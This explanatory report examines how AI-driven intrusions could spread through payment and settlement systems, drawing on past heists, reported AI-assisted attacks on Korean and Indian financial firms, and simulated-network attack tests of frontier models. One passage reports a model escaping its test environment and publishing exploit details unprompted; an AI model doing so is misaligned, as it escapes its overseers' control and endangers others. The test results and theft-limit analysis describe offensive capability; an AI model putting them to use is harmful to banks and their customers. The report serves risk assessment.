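# Autonomous AI intrusion into payment and settlement systems: how the damage could spread and what limits it

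## How banks pay each other and where an intrusion can do harm

A payment system is the set of rules, accounts and technology that banks use to send each other money. In most currencies, a few of these systems handle nearly all large payments, from house purchases to loans between banks, and every bank depends on them, either directly or through another bank. A break-in at one point can therefore harm firms whose own systems the intruder never entered.

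That danger is old, but AI agents can now do much of the work of a break-in that skilled people used to do by hand. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks on a computer. On 7 July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system, issued a warning about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, Rehn (2026), the board's first vice-chair, described the worst case as a single attack that spreads through payment, settlement or securities systems to the whole financial system. How plausible that is depends on how money moves through these systems.

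### One payment from order to arrival

Suppose a manufacturer in Milan owes a supplier in Lyon €20 million and orders its bank to pay. The bank checks who gave the order, whether the account holds enough and whether the law forbids the payment. It then takes €20 million off the manufacturer's balance, but no money has reached the supplier yet.

Next, the paying bank sends an instruction, often over a messaging network such as Swift, a bank-owned cooperative. Swift carries payment instructions but does not hold the money. In the United States, banks can reach the central bank's payment services through FedLine, a set of connections that the Federal Reserve runs itself.

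The instruction goes to a system run by the central bank, where both banks hold accounts. The system checks that the instruction comes from the paying bank and that that bank's balance covers the sum. It then lowers the paying bank's balance by €20 million and raises the receiving bank's by the same amount. This step, called settlement, discharges the debt between the banks. The receiving bank sees the credit and adds €20 million to the supplier's account.

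Banks settle this way because a balance at the central bank is the safest money they can hold. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes it as free of credit and liquidity risk, whereas a balance at a commercial bank carries the risk that the bank will be unable to pay.

Many institutions have no account of their own in the system and pay through a participant, which is a bank or other firm with a direct connection. On T2, the euro area's main system for large payments, 13.4% of the value that direct participants sent in 2025 was on behalf of institutions outside their own group, according to the European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). More than three quarters of that value came from outside the European Economic Area. When a participant goes down, its client banks lose access to euro payments too.

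The central bank's system can check that an instruction came over the paying bank's connection and that the money is there, but not whether the manufacturer in Milan ever gave the order. Thieves exploited this weakness in 2016, when they sent false instructions in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank.

### Gross and net settlement

T2 is a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, which means it settles each payment individually and immediately in central bank money. The Fedwire Funds Service, which the Federal Reserve runs for dollar payments, works the same way. T2 settled an average of €1,932.8 billion a day in 2025, so it moves the equivalent of the euro area's yearly output in about eight working days. Fedwire averaged $4.5 trillion a day in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight*. An operator's release that Business Wire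 carried in July 2025 put the figure at more than $4.7 trillion.

A typical payment is much smaller than those totals suggest. On T2, the median payment in 2025 was €6,770 and the average was €4.5 million. On Fedwire, the median in 2024 was about $18,000 and the average was $5.4 million. Most transfers are customer payments, but payments between banks make up most of the value.

The alternative to gross settlement is net settlement, in which banks let payments accumulate and then settle only the differences. If bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C €90 million and C owes A €80 million, gross settlement takes three payments totalling €270 million. Under net settlement, a clearing house offsets the three debts, so A pays in €20 million and B and C each receive €10 million.

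Netting saves a great deal of money, but no bank is paid until the cycle ends. If B drops out before then and the clearing house removes B's debts from the list, C owes €80 million instead of receiving €10 million. Clearing houses hold collateral and have rules for sharing losses to avoid this kind of unwinding.

Net positions still need a final payment in central bank money. In the United States, the National Settlement Service handles these payments for private clearing arrangements, such as those that process checks. It served 13 arrangements in 2024 and settled about $131.8 billion a day in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Settlement Service (NSS)* (2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of Fedwire's daily value, though each net dollar represents more than a dollar of underlying payments.

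Some systems sit between the two designs. CHIPS, a private American network for large payments, uses an algorithm to reduce the money that banks must put in. It carried $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, and each dollar of funding supported $26 of payments, according to *CHIPS Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026), a release from its owner, The Clearing House.

Securities trades involve two more kinds of institution. A clearing house for shares, bonds or derivatives usually places itself between buyer and seller, so that each deals with the clearing house and neither has to worry about the other's solvency. A securities depository records who owns what. The Fedwire Securities Service, for example, held $118.7 trillion of securities at the end of 2025 and transferred about $2.6 trillion a day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Securities Service* (2026).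 Most trades in the euro area's shared securities platform settle by delivery versus payment, meaning the security changes hands only if the cash does too.

The industry calls these shared systems financial market infrastructures, and they depend on one another. In 2025, T2 settled €331.9 billion a day for other infrastructures, about 17 per cent of its total by value. If T2 stops, those infrastructures cannot complete their own operations.

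### Paying out of what comes in

In the same example under gross settlement, A starts the day with €100 million, and B and C start with nothing. A pays B, B uses that money to pay C, and C uses it to pay A. The same €100 million has cleared €270 million of debt.

Liquidity is money that a bank can use at once to make payments. On T2 it has three sources: incoming payments, the balance already in the account, and intraday credit, which is an interest-free loan from the central bank, backed by collateral and repaid by the end of the day. A bank that kept enough idle money to cover all its outgoing payments would give up better uses for it, so banks time their payments around what they expect to receive. If an account holds too little for a payment, T2 queues the payment and rejects it at the close if the money hasn't arrived.

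If an intruder stops B from sending payments, B can still receive them. *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, explains that on Fedwire the balance of a bank in this situation keeps rising. A pays its €100 million and the money stays at B. C receives nothing, so it cannot pay A. A and C are then both short of money, although they are healthy banks and nothing has been stolen.

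Something close to this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, American banks held $13 billion in overnight balances and sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire, so they used each dollar about 125 times a day. When several large banks stopped operating, payments to them kept arriving and the money got stuck in their accounts. The Federal Reserve had to lend heavily and buy Treasury securities to replace it.

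The figure of 125 cannot be assumed to hold today, because central banks have since created far more reserves and banks rarely need to borrow during the day. On T2, the share of payments that drew on the credit line fell from 10.5 per cent in January 2016 to between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent in 2025, partly because of changes in method. The credit lines open at the start of the day totalled €2,160.4 billion, more than an average day's payments. The Federal Reserve also attributes its low intraday lending to high overnight balances.

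Banks together therefore have larger reserves to absorb missed payments, but one bank's spare money helps another only if the first bank pays or lends it. Contagion models built on Fedwire data from 2018, when reserves were already large, still show that other banks would run short if one big bank stopped sending payments.

### Why a final payment is hard to reverse

The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". T2 gives the same kind of finality within the day. Once the balances have changed, the paying bank cannot reverse the payment, even if it made a mistake or a thief gave the order.

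Finality protects banks that have already passed on the money they received. B received €100 million from A and immediately sent on €90 million. If A could undo its payment an hour later, B's account would be short. A careful bank in B's place would therefore wait before spending anything it received. Banks would then reuse incoming money much more slowly and would need to hold more of it idle.

The victim of a theft therefore depends on others to recover the money. The bank has to find where the money went, ask the receiving bank to freeze it or get a court to order this, and then get a new payment sent back. This works only while the money is still at the receiving bank, so a fraud that takes minutes can cause a permanent loss.

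Finality also complicates repair after an attack on records. A company can often recover altered files by restoring the previous night's backup, but a central bank that did so would erase every payment it had made final since that backup.

### Three places and three harms

An intruder can get into a participant, a supplier that many participants share, or the central system itself. Shared suppliers include cloud companies, software makers and messaging networks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two problems with shared suppliers. Many firms may run the same flawed software, so one weakness exposes them all, or many may depend on one provider, so its failure stops them all at once.

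An intrusion can cause theft, an outage or corrupted records, which are balances or transactions that someone has altered so that their owner can no longer trust them. How far the harm spreads depends on its type and where the intrusion happens.

| Place of intrusion | Theft | Outage | Corrupted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant | Stays local, unless the loss breaks the bank | Can spread if the bank is large, because others wait for its payments | Stays local at first; can spread if the bank stops paying while it checks its books |
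| Shared supplier | Separate local losses, possibly at many firms | Can spread, because many banks stop together | Can spread, because the same errors enter many banks' books |
| Central system | Can spread through doubt about everyone's balances | Can spread, because no bank can settle there | Can spread, because no bank knows for sure what it holds |

Theft tends to stay local because, within one currency, stolen money that has moved over an RTGS system still sits in some bank's account at the central bank. The victim loses money, but the banks as a group can pay each other as before. An outage, by contrast, traps money or stops it from moving, which harms whoever was waiting for it.

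How much harm a Fedwire participant's outage does depends on the participant's size. Money and Banking reports that in 2018 the five most active of Fedwire's roughly 6,500 institutions sent close to half of the value. Most participants could stop sending payments for a day with little effect on the others.

The harm from corrupted records is the hardest to classify because much depends on how quickly the owner notices. A bank that finds the false entries within an hour faces an afternoon of disruption. If it finds them after a week, it has spent that week making payments based on wrong balances, and other banks have relied on those payments.

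### What "systemic" and "autonomous" mean

An event is systemic if it impairs financial services across the economy. The amount of money stolen is a poor guide to this. A large bank could cover a billion-dollar theft from its own capital and open as usual the next day, while an outage without any theft could hold up wages and trades across a country.

Systemic damage would still be hard to cause. The ECB counted two incidents with major impact on T2 in 2025, yet the system was available 99.8 per cent of the time. Adrian and colleagues cite one of these, the February 2025 outage, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's system as evidence that operational trouble can spill into core markets. Neither involved an attacker. They show that such spillovers can happen, but not whether an intruder could keep a system down long enough to do systemic damage.

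An autonomous AI intrusion is a break-in in which AI agents carry out most steps, with few or no human decisions. The term excludes much of what newspapers call AI hacking, where a person runs the operation and uses a model for single stages, such as writing a deceptive email or scanning for weak points.

Autonomous intrusion covers two different situations. In one, people choose the victim and the goal, and AI agents do the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept back from general release, has shown the necessary skill in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network without human help. People set the exercise, so the result is evidence of what the model can do on its own once given a task.

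In the other, the AI acts without instruction. The IMF note also gives an example of this, in which the same model escaped its closed environment during a controlled security test and published details of the exploit on public websites without being told to. No bank or payment system was involved, and publishing an exploit is far from issuing a false payment order. But the episode means that a definition of autonomous intrusion cannot assume a criminal is directing the AI.

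The immediate concern for payment systems is AI intrusion directed by people. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to make attacks faster and broader more than to create new kinds. A small gang working by hand has time to study one bank, perhaps two. AI agents could work on many at once, so outages that would have stayed local if they had come one at a time could happen on the same day.

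## What past thefts from interbank systems show

Over the past decade, thieves have repeatedly broken into the systems of banks, or of the suppliers that connect them, and sent false payment instructions from there. Some of these thefts exceeded $100 million, but none stopped a payment system or caused other banks to fail. As far as anyone has reported, people planned and carried out all of them. Some of the factors that limited the damage would also work against AI agents, but others worked only because the thieves were few, slow or careless.

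### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Bangladesh Bank keeps part of its country's foreign reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 4 February 2016, thieves with stolen access to the bank's systems sent the New York Fed 35 false instructions over Swift. They tried to steal $951 million, according to a BBC investigation cited in the Daily Tribune's *Near perfect heist* (2022). US prosecutors blame hackers working for North Korea.

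The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30, worth about $850 million. It had not recognised a theft, and stopped those orders largely because of a coincidence. Reuters reported that the address of the receiving branch contained a word that was also the name of an unrelated company on a US sanctions list, and that this sent the orders to staff for review.

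A bank in Sri Lanka received $20 million of the money that left, but returned it after another bank on the route queried a misspelling in the recipient's name. The other $81 million reached four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025).

Bangladesh Bank took about two days to discover the theft, partly because of the weekend. A public holiday in the Philippines then delayed its request to freeze the money. According to testimony in the Philippine Senate, the RCBC branch paid out about $58 million on 9 February, after the request had arrived. Bangladesh Bank alleged that the money moved through fictitious accounts and remittance companies, according to a summary by Milbank (2020), a law firm for one of the defendants in a later lawsuit. Much of the money ended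 up in casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover, and investigators lost track of it there.

About $15 million was returned later in 2016 after a casino operator handed it over, which leaves roughly $66 million missing. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos ($21.3 million), its largest penalty until then, according to Central Banking's *Philippines central bank fines RCBC over Bangladesh heist*, but the fine does not repay the victim.

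Bangladesh Bank has been trying to recover the rest through the courts. It sued in a US federal court in 2019, but the court dismissed the case because the bank had not made out a racketeering claim, according to the Inquirer's *US court dismisses Bangladesh suit vs RCBC*. The bank filed again in a New York state court in May 2020. InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied* reported that RCBC tried and failed to have that case moved elsewhere. An appeal court struck out three of the claims in February 2024 and let the others proceed. The case was still open in March 2026, when the judge in the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) ruled on which documents to keep sealed.

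The Bangladeshi courts have been no quicker. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered $81 million confiscated from RCBC, but the head of the police investigation then clarified that nobody had seized the money yet, according to bdnews24.com's *Reserve theft* (2025). In November 2026 the investigators' report in the criminal case was postponed for the hundredth time, as bdnews24.com's Bengali edition (2026) reported. The victim has spent more than ten years trying to recover money that the thieves got out in less than a week.

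### Ecuador, Taiwan and Mexico

Thieves had done something similar a year earlier to Banco del Austro, a commercial bank in Ecuador. Over about ten days in January 2015, they sent at least a dozen false payment orders to Wells Fargo, the American bank where Banco del Austro kept its dollars. Wells Fargo transferred about $12 million, most of it to companies in Hong Kong.

Banco del Austro sued Wells Fargo, arguing that it should have noticed payments so unlike the Ecuadorian bank's usual ones. Wells Fargo replied that the orders had come over Banco del Austro's own authenticated connection. Both statements could be true, since authentication shows only which connection an order came over. Neither bank told Swift about the theft, which it first heard of from Reuters in 2016, after thieves had robbed Bangladesh Bank. The public record of such thefts is therefore probably incomplete, although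 a systemic one would have been hard to hide.

Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan lost much less. In October 2017, thieves sent about $60 million of its money to accounts in Sri Lanka, Cambodia and the United States. The bank noticed quickly and the receiving banks froze nearly all of it, so the expected loss was under $500,000. Sri Lankan police arrested people who had tried to withdraw the money sent there.

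In April and May 2018, thieves stole about 300 million pesos (roughly $15 million) from five institutions through SPEI, the domestic electronic transfer system run by the Bank of Mexico, the country's central bank. They sent false orders from the systems that some banks and other firms used to connect to SPEI. The money came from the institutions' own accounts, not their customers'. Accomplices withdrew much of it in cash at bank branches.

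The Bank of Mexico said that nobody had broken into the central SPEI system. As a precaution, it moved affected firms to a slower backup connection, and some transfers that normally took seconds took hours. Customers of banks that had lost nothing also had to wait.

### Brazil, 2025

About three quarters of Brazil's population use Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. Each transfer settles individually and is final, as on the large-value systems. Many smaller firms buy their connection to Pix from a technology supplier instead of building their own. In 2025, thieves got in through two of these suppliers.

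The first was C&M Software. *Multi million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025), a study by LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry, reconstructs the night of 30 June. At 12:18 a.m., two platforms noticed unusual cryptocurrency purchases. At 2 a.m., money began leaving the reserve account of BMP, a financial firm that used C&M. BMP found out at 4 a.m., when an executive at another bank contacted it about a $3.3 million Pix transfer that had just arrived. BMP contacted C&M an hour later.

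Nobody has published a final figure for the loss. According to BTW Media's *Pix after hours*, police said more than R$540 million (about $100 million) had left one firm and that they had blocked R$270 million. LACNIC's *Ataque billonario al sistema financiero brasileño* (2025), the Spanish version of the study, reports totals ranging from R$400 million to R$3 billion. It also cites a preliminary central bank estimate of R$800 million from eight institutions. The police figure is the most reliable of these, though it covers only one firm, and the R$3 billion looks like an early guess.

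Police arrested a C&M employee who allegedly sold his credentials to the thieves (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). C&M denied that its software had a flaw. BTW Media notes that this doesn't settle whether one person's access should have been enough to move so much money.

The central bank cut off the institutions that connected through C&M. It then let them back on working days between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., with transfer limits and extra monitoring. This affected more institutions than the eight that reportedly lost money, but accounts differ on how many. LACNIC reports disruption at almost 300, whereas a source told Reuters that C&M served about two dozen small institutions.

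Two months later, on 29 August, thieves got in through Sinqia, another supplier. Evertec's *Form 8-K* (2025), a regulatory filing by Sinqia's American parent company, puts the false transfers from two institutions at about R$710 million ($130 million). Sinqia noticed the same day and stopped processing Pix payments. Early press reports, such as teiss' *Hackers target Brazil's Pix system in $77 million attempted theft*, gave a lower figure of R$420 million, of which the central bank had stopped about R$350 million. Evertec's figure is more reliable because the company had access to the transaction records and was answerable to investors for what it filed.

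By November 2025, Sinqia's clients had confirmed that they had recovered the "vast majority" of the money, Evertec's chief executive said in the *Earnings call transcript* (2025). That is unusual for Pix, where victims recovered on average only 9.3% of the value they disputed in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The standard refund procedure could freeze money only in the first account that received it, and fraudsters usually move it to other accounts. The Sinqia transfers were very large and the central bank noticed them within hours, which probably explains much of the difference.

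Thieves robbed two of the 24 institutions that used Sinqia to connect to Pix. The central bank did not let Sinqia resume the service until 15 September, according to Evertec's *Commitments and Contingencies*. The other 22 institutions lost no money but could not use Sinqia's connection to Pix for 17 days.

In January 2026, Banco do Nordeste suspended Pix after an attack on a supplier, and BTG Pactual, a large investment bank, later did the same after an $18 million attack, as The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack* reported.

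### The sums compared

Brazilian figures in the table use a rate of about 5.4 reais to the dollar.

| Theft | Where the thieves got in | Ordered | Left the victims | Came back | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco del Austro, 2015 | One bank | About $12m | About $12m | A part | More than a week |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | One central bank, as a customer of another | $951m | $101m | About $35m | About two days |
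| Far Eastern, 2017 | One bank | About $60m | About $60m | Nearly all | A few days at most |
| SPEI, 2018 | Several participants | No reliable total | About $15m | No reliable total | Varied; the thefts recurred over several weeks |
| C&M, 2025 | Shared supplier | No reliable total | About $100m from BMP, perhaps $150m in all | Police blocked about $50m | Two hours at BMP |
| Sinqia, 2025 | Shared supplier | About $130m | About $130m | The "vast majority" | Same day |

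Fast detection helped, but recovery depended more on whether the money was still in a bank account when someone asked for it back. BMP knew within two hours, and police still blocked only about half of what it had lost. Most of the money stolen from Far Eastern was still in bank accounts, but in the Philippines the money had become casino chips, and in Brazil some of it had probably become cryptocurrency.

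### Why none of these thefts became systemic

In all six cases, the central ledger kept working and the thieves never got into it. They sent orders that looked valid, and the system settled them like any others. The thieves also needed the system to keep running, because stopping it would have stranded the stolen money. These thefts are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an intruder wanted to cause an outage or corrupt the central records.

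The losses were also small compared with what the systems move, and would probably have had little effect on other banks. Fedwire carried about $3 trillion a day in 2016, so even the full $951 million would have been about 0.03% of one day's payments. The Brazilian thefts were proportionally larger. Pix moved more than R$26 trillion in 2024, or about R$72 billion a day, so R$800 million was roughly 1% of a day's value.

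The harm to the victim depends on how large the loss is relative to its own resources. Bangladesh held about $28 billion in reserves and could absorb the loss. A small payment firm might not survive losing R$500 million, and its customers might withdraw their money before they knew whether it would. Outside the banking system, customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance rushed to withdraw money after a $6.3 billion theft in autumn 2026, as Reuters reported in *Binance sees spike in withdrawals as exchange returns online* (2026).

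The thieves also had to get the money out. Those in the Bangladesh case needed accounts at RCBC, people to empty them and casinos that would take the money. Those in Mexico needed people to stand at bank counters. In Brazil, a company called Monexa, set up only 19 days earlier, received more than $8 million from the C&M theft through five transfers. Each of these helpers takes a cut and can make a mistake or talk to the police. Arranging for enough of them to handle a billion dollars takes time and leaves evidence.

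Most of the disruption to firms that had lost nothing came from the response to the thefts. The Bank of Mexico slowed payments to make them safer, and Brazil's central bank cut off whole groups of institutions because it could not yet tell which of their payments were genuine. These decisions were reasonable and kept the thefts from continuing. But they also caused partial outages for many firms when only a few had been robbed, and this was the closest any of these cases came to spreading.

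### Which limits would hold against AI agents

The balance in the victim's account limits how much any attacker can steal. An AI agent may be able to write a thousand false orders in a minute, but the central system will not pay out more than the account holds plus any credit the central bank allows. The accounts that settle Pix payments cannot be overdrawn. The limit is higher on systems with large credit lines, such as T2.

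Anyone who directs AI agents and wants money would also need a working payment system. That need does not protect against a government that wants to do damage or an AI system that pursues some goal of its own.

An intruder using AI would be less likely to make the misspelling that saved $20 million in 2016, because language models seldom misspell common words. Such an intruder could also write plausible answers when a bank queries a payment. But the sanctions check would have flagged the same word no matter who had written the order. Automatic checks like this don't depend on the attacker making mistakes, though this one found the theft by accident, and a check designed to find thefts would be better.

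Speed matters most after the money has left, when the victim must get it frozen before the thieves move it on. At BMP, the first warning came from a banker at another firm at four in the morning. If AI agents handled the onward transfers, they could pass the money through many accounts before anyone raised the alarm. Banks can automate their response too, but Pix's 9.3% recovery rate suggests that ordinary fraudsters were already moving money faster than banks could freeze it, without much help from AI.

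AI agents would make it easier to get the stolen money out, but probably not easy. Much of the work is clerical, such as setting up companies, applying for accounts and tracking transfers, and agents could do a good deal of it, but they could not collect cash from a branch. Cryptocurrency removes the need for cash, but cryptocurrency platforms still have to accept the money, and on the night of the C&M theft two platforms noticed something wrong before BMP did.

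Large sums are also conspicuous. The average Pix transfer is R$456, according to Monitor do Mercado, so the $3.3 million payment that alerted BMP was nearly 40,000 times the usual size. The thieves would have needed about 1.75 million average-sized transfers to move R$800 million, and many accounts to receive them. AI could manage that many transfers more easily than a human gang, but every account would still need an identity that a bank will accept.

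The limit most likely to weaken is the number of victims thieves can hit at one time. Sinqia was attacked two months after C&M, so the central bank could deal with one supplier and then the other. Even many simultaneous thefts would not drain a big settlement system. To take 1% of what Fedwire moved on an average day in 2024, thieves would need to steal the full amount ordered in the Bangladesh theft 47 times, or the $81 million actually taken in it more than 550 times.

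The response to a wave of thefts could still do harm. BTW Media found that in July 2026 the Brazilian central bank listed only three connection suppliers as compliant under its new certification process. Others were winding down or had no clients. If thieves got in through all three at once, the central bank would have to choose between letting the false payments continue and cutting off most of the smaller firms that rely on a supplier to reach Pix. If it cut them off, their customers would be unable to pay by Pix, even if the thieves had taken nothing from most of those firms. Big banks with their own connections could carry on.

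## What AI agents have done at financial firms and in tests

In the autumn of 2026, officials in South Korea and India reported two waves of break-ins at financial firms and blamed AI agents for much of the work. The intruders took customer data in South Korea and money in India. Neither wave stopped a payment system, and the known losses are far smaller than those in Brazil a year earlier. But the intruders reached many firms within weeks, and in India they took the money within hours of getting in.

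### South Korea

The Korean break-ins became known on 30 September. A week later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that they had affected at least seven institutions and at least 68,000 people. About 25,000 of those people were Shinhan Bank customers. The intruders exposed their names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing details.

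By 14 October the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). The firms included four banks, four savings banks and several cryptocurrency and online investment businesses. Some records contained resident registration numbers, which identify a person for life, but the regulator had found no sign that the intruders got account or card numbers.

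The damage was very uneven. KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119 customers and Hana Bank one affecting 89, according to Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*. Hana had confirmed no customer losses by 19 October. The intruders had entered internal support systems, not the core networks where banks keep balances and make payments. Fraudsters can later use stolen data to deceive customers, but a data leak doesn't prevent a bank from paying other banks.

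Officials believe AI agents were involved partly because investigators found traces of an AI hacking tool at several banks (Lee, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026). On 6 October the country's president said the hackers appeared to have used AI (CNA, *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used*, 2026). Based on its own research, the American security company CrowdStrike attributed break-ins at several Korean firms to an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, who used AI tools (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The hacker seemed to be after money, and the police did not yet know whether they were looking for one person or a group (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026).

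This evidence makes AI use likely, but it doesn't show how much the AI did by itself. Although traces of a tool show that someone ran it, a person may still have picked each victim and approved each step. In mid-October the regulator was still calling these "suspected" AI attacks.

### India

On 8 and 9 October, thieves made more than 700 unauthorised instant transfers from accounts that two Mumbai lenders held at ICICI Bank. They took about $2 million, according to a police complaint described in VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026). The average transfer was under $3,000, compared with an average of $27 million for the 35 orders sent by the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank.

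Also on 9 October, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, warned that hackers were moving money out of lenders' own systems, "possibly" with the help of AI. Another lender, the microfinance company Spandana Sphoorty, reported that 78 million rupees (less than $1 million) had gone from one of its bank accounts to 82 other accounts, according to IANS's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026). It is uncertain whether AI agents carried out either theft, because CERT-In described AI use across the campaign rather than in each theft.

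In a firmer joint advisory in November, the home ministry's cybercrime centre and CERT-In said that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial firms and steal money (Ranjan, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, 2026). Individual cases involved unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. The thieves then deleted transaction records, which made the money harder to trace and recover.

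CERT-In updated its own warning in the same week, listing non-bank lenders, fintech firms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among those attacked, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the agency also said the attackers' AI could carry out large parts of an attack "with minimal human intervention". Of the official statements on either country's attacks, this comes closest to describing an autonomous intrusion.

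After the October warning, CERT-In was still receiving reports of successful break-ins, some at firms that had since taken corrective measures. In several cases, attackers returned to firms that had only partly fixed their weaknesses. An AI agent can easily recheck old victims that a human gang might not bother with, so a partial repair probably protects a firm for less time than it used to.

### Hours instead of days

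CERT-In also found that AI agents had cut the time between entry and final damage "from days to a few hours", according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A bank that once had days to notice an intruder before any money left now has to do so within hours. In Brazil, BMP learned of its theft only two hours after the money began to move, but that was still too late to save about half of it.

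CERT-In gives no number of cases or average, so its finding indicates a trend but not a measured speed. Two American figures are consistent with that trend. The FBI has warned that attackers can gain privileged access, meaning the rights of a system administrator, in under three hours, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours* (2026). CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, according to *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. That average covers criminal break-ins in general, so AI can explain only part of it.

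### What India has not counted

CERT-In published another advisory in mid-November about unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and technology suppliers that support government-linked payments. In some cases the attackers altered business records, and the false payments then went through normal approval because nobody independently checked the changes. CERT-In did not disclose how much the victims lost or name a culprit in these cases.

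*Indian Banks’ Cyber Claims Estimated Above ₹150 Crore* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the closest figure to a total, a Business Standard estimate that Indian banks' cyber-insurance claims had passed 1.5 billion rupees this financial year. The estimate is a poor substitute for a total because it includes attacks unrelated to AI and excludes uninsured losses. It amounts to less than $20 million, under a fifth of what left BMP in one night.

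The AI-assisted thefts reported so far are small compared with other thefts from banks through payment systems. That may be because most of the victims were small firms with modest balances. Victims of larger thefts may also not have reported them, just as Banco del Austro did not report its theft to Swift.

### Tests on simulated networks

Tests show more clearly what AI can do alone, because the testers can see every step and know that nobody helped. The UK AI Security Institute had security experts build a simulated corporate network with weaknesses like those in real companies. A model has to complete 32 steps, moving from an ordinary part of the network to a protected database and taking data from it. A human expert would need about 14 to 20 hours to do this.

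A second simulation has only seven steps, but each is longer. The model must get from an office network into the controls of a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling, which would take an expert about 15 hours. Crisanto and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Corporate network, full runs | Power plant, full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models of late 2025 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
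| GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the AI company OpenAI (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | None |

Within about half a year, the best result on the corporate network went from no full runs to more than half. The institute also estimates the longest cyber task that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a person would need. That length has recently doubled about every 4.7 months, compared with the institute's previous estimate of every eight months.

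Developers have since released stronger models. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling at the same rate from April to December 2026, the newest models can handle tasks about three times as long as Mythos Preview could. This estimate extrapolates from a short trend, and a simulation that a model already completes most of the time cannot measure much further progress.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so criminals could not simply buy it. But in July 2026 the institute estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, open models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November. The Korean and Indian attacks fall in or near that period, but this does not prove that the attackers used a model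 that strong, and they may not have needed one.

### The price of an attempt

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), another BIS paper, estimates the cost of such an attack. A full attempt uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. At mid-2026 prices, that cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

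The last figure is the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a weak model can use up 100 million tokens without making progress. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on the corporate network, so each success there would have cost about $8,000 to $17,000. An expert charging $200 an hour would do the same work for $3,000 to $4,000.

In the spring of 2026, the strongest model was probably not cheaper than a skilled person, but whoever controlled it could run fifty copies at once without having to find fifty experts willing to commit a crime. The price of a given level of AI skill also tends to fall quickly. Even $17,000 is less than 1 per cent of what the thieves took from the two lenders in Mumbai.

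Aldasoro and colleagues argue that attacking costs less than defending, even if both sides have the same AI. A bank has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. This is true of breaking in, but less so of getting the money out, where several of the earlier thefts partly failed.

### Why a bank is harder than a simulation

The simulated networks had no defenders to watch for the intruder or disconnect machines that behaved oddly, so the model faced little penalty for doing things that would normally set off an alarm. The networks also had fewer computers, users and files than a real company's, which made them easier to search and navigate. The institute therefore concluded only that the models can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once they have access to the network.

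A model that fails nineteen times and succeeds on the twentieth try passes a test, but at a bank with a good monitoring team, any of the failed tries could raise an alarm that ends the attack. Repeated attacks on a bank are also less independent than repeated test runs, because every run of a simulation starts from the same position, while a bank that has caught one attack will usually change something before the next.

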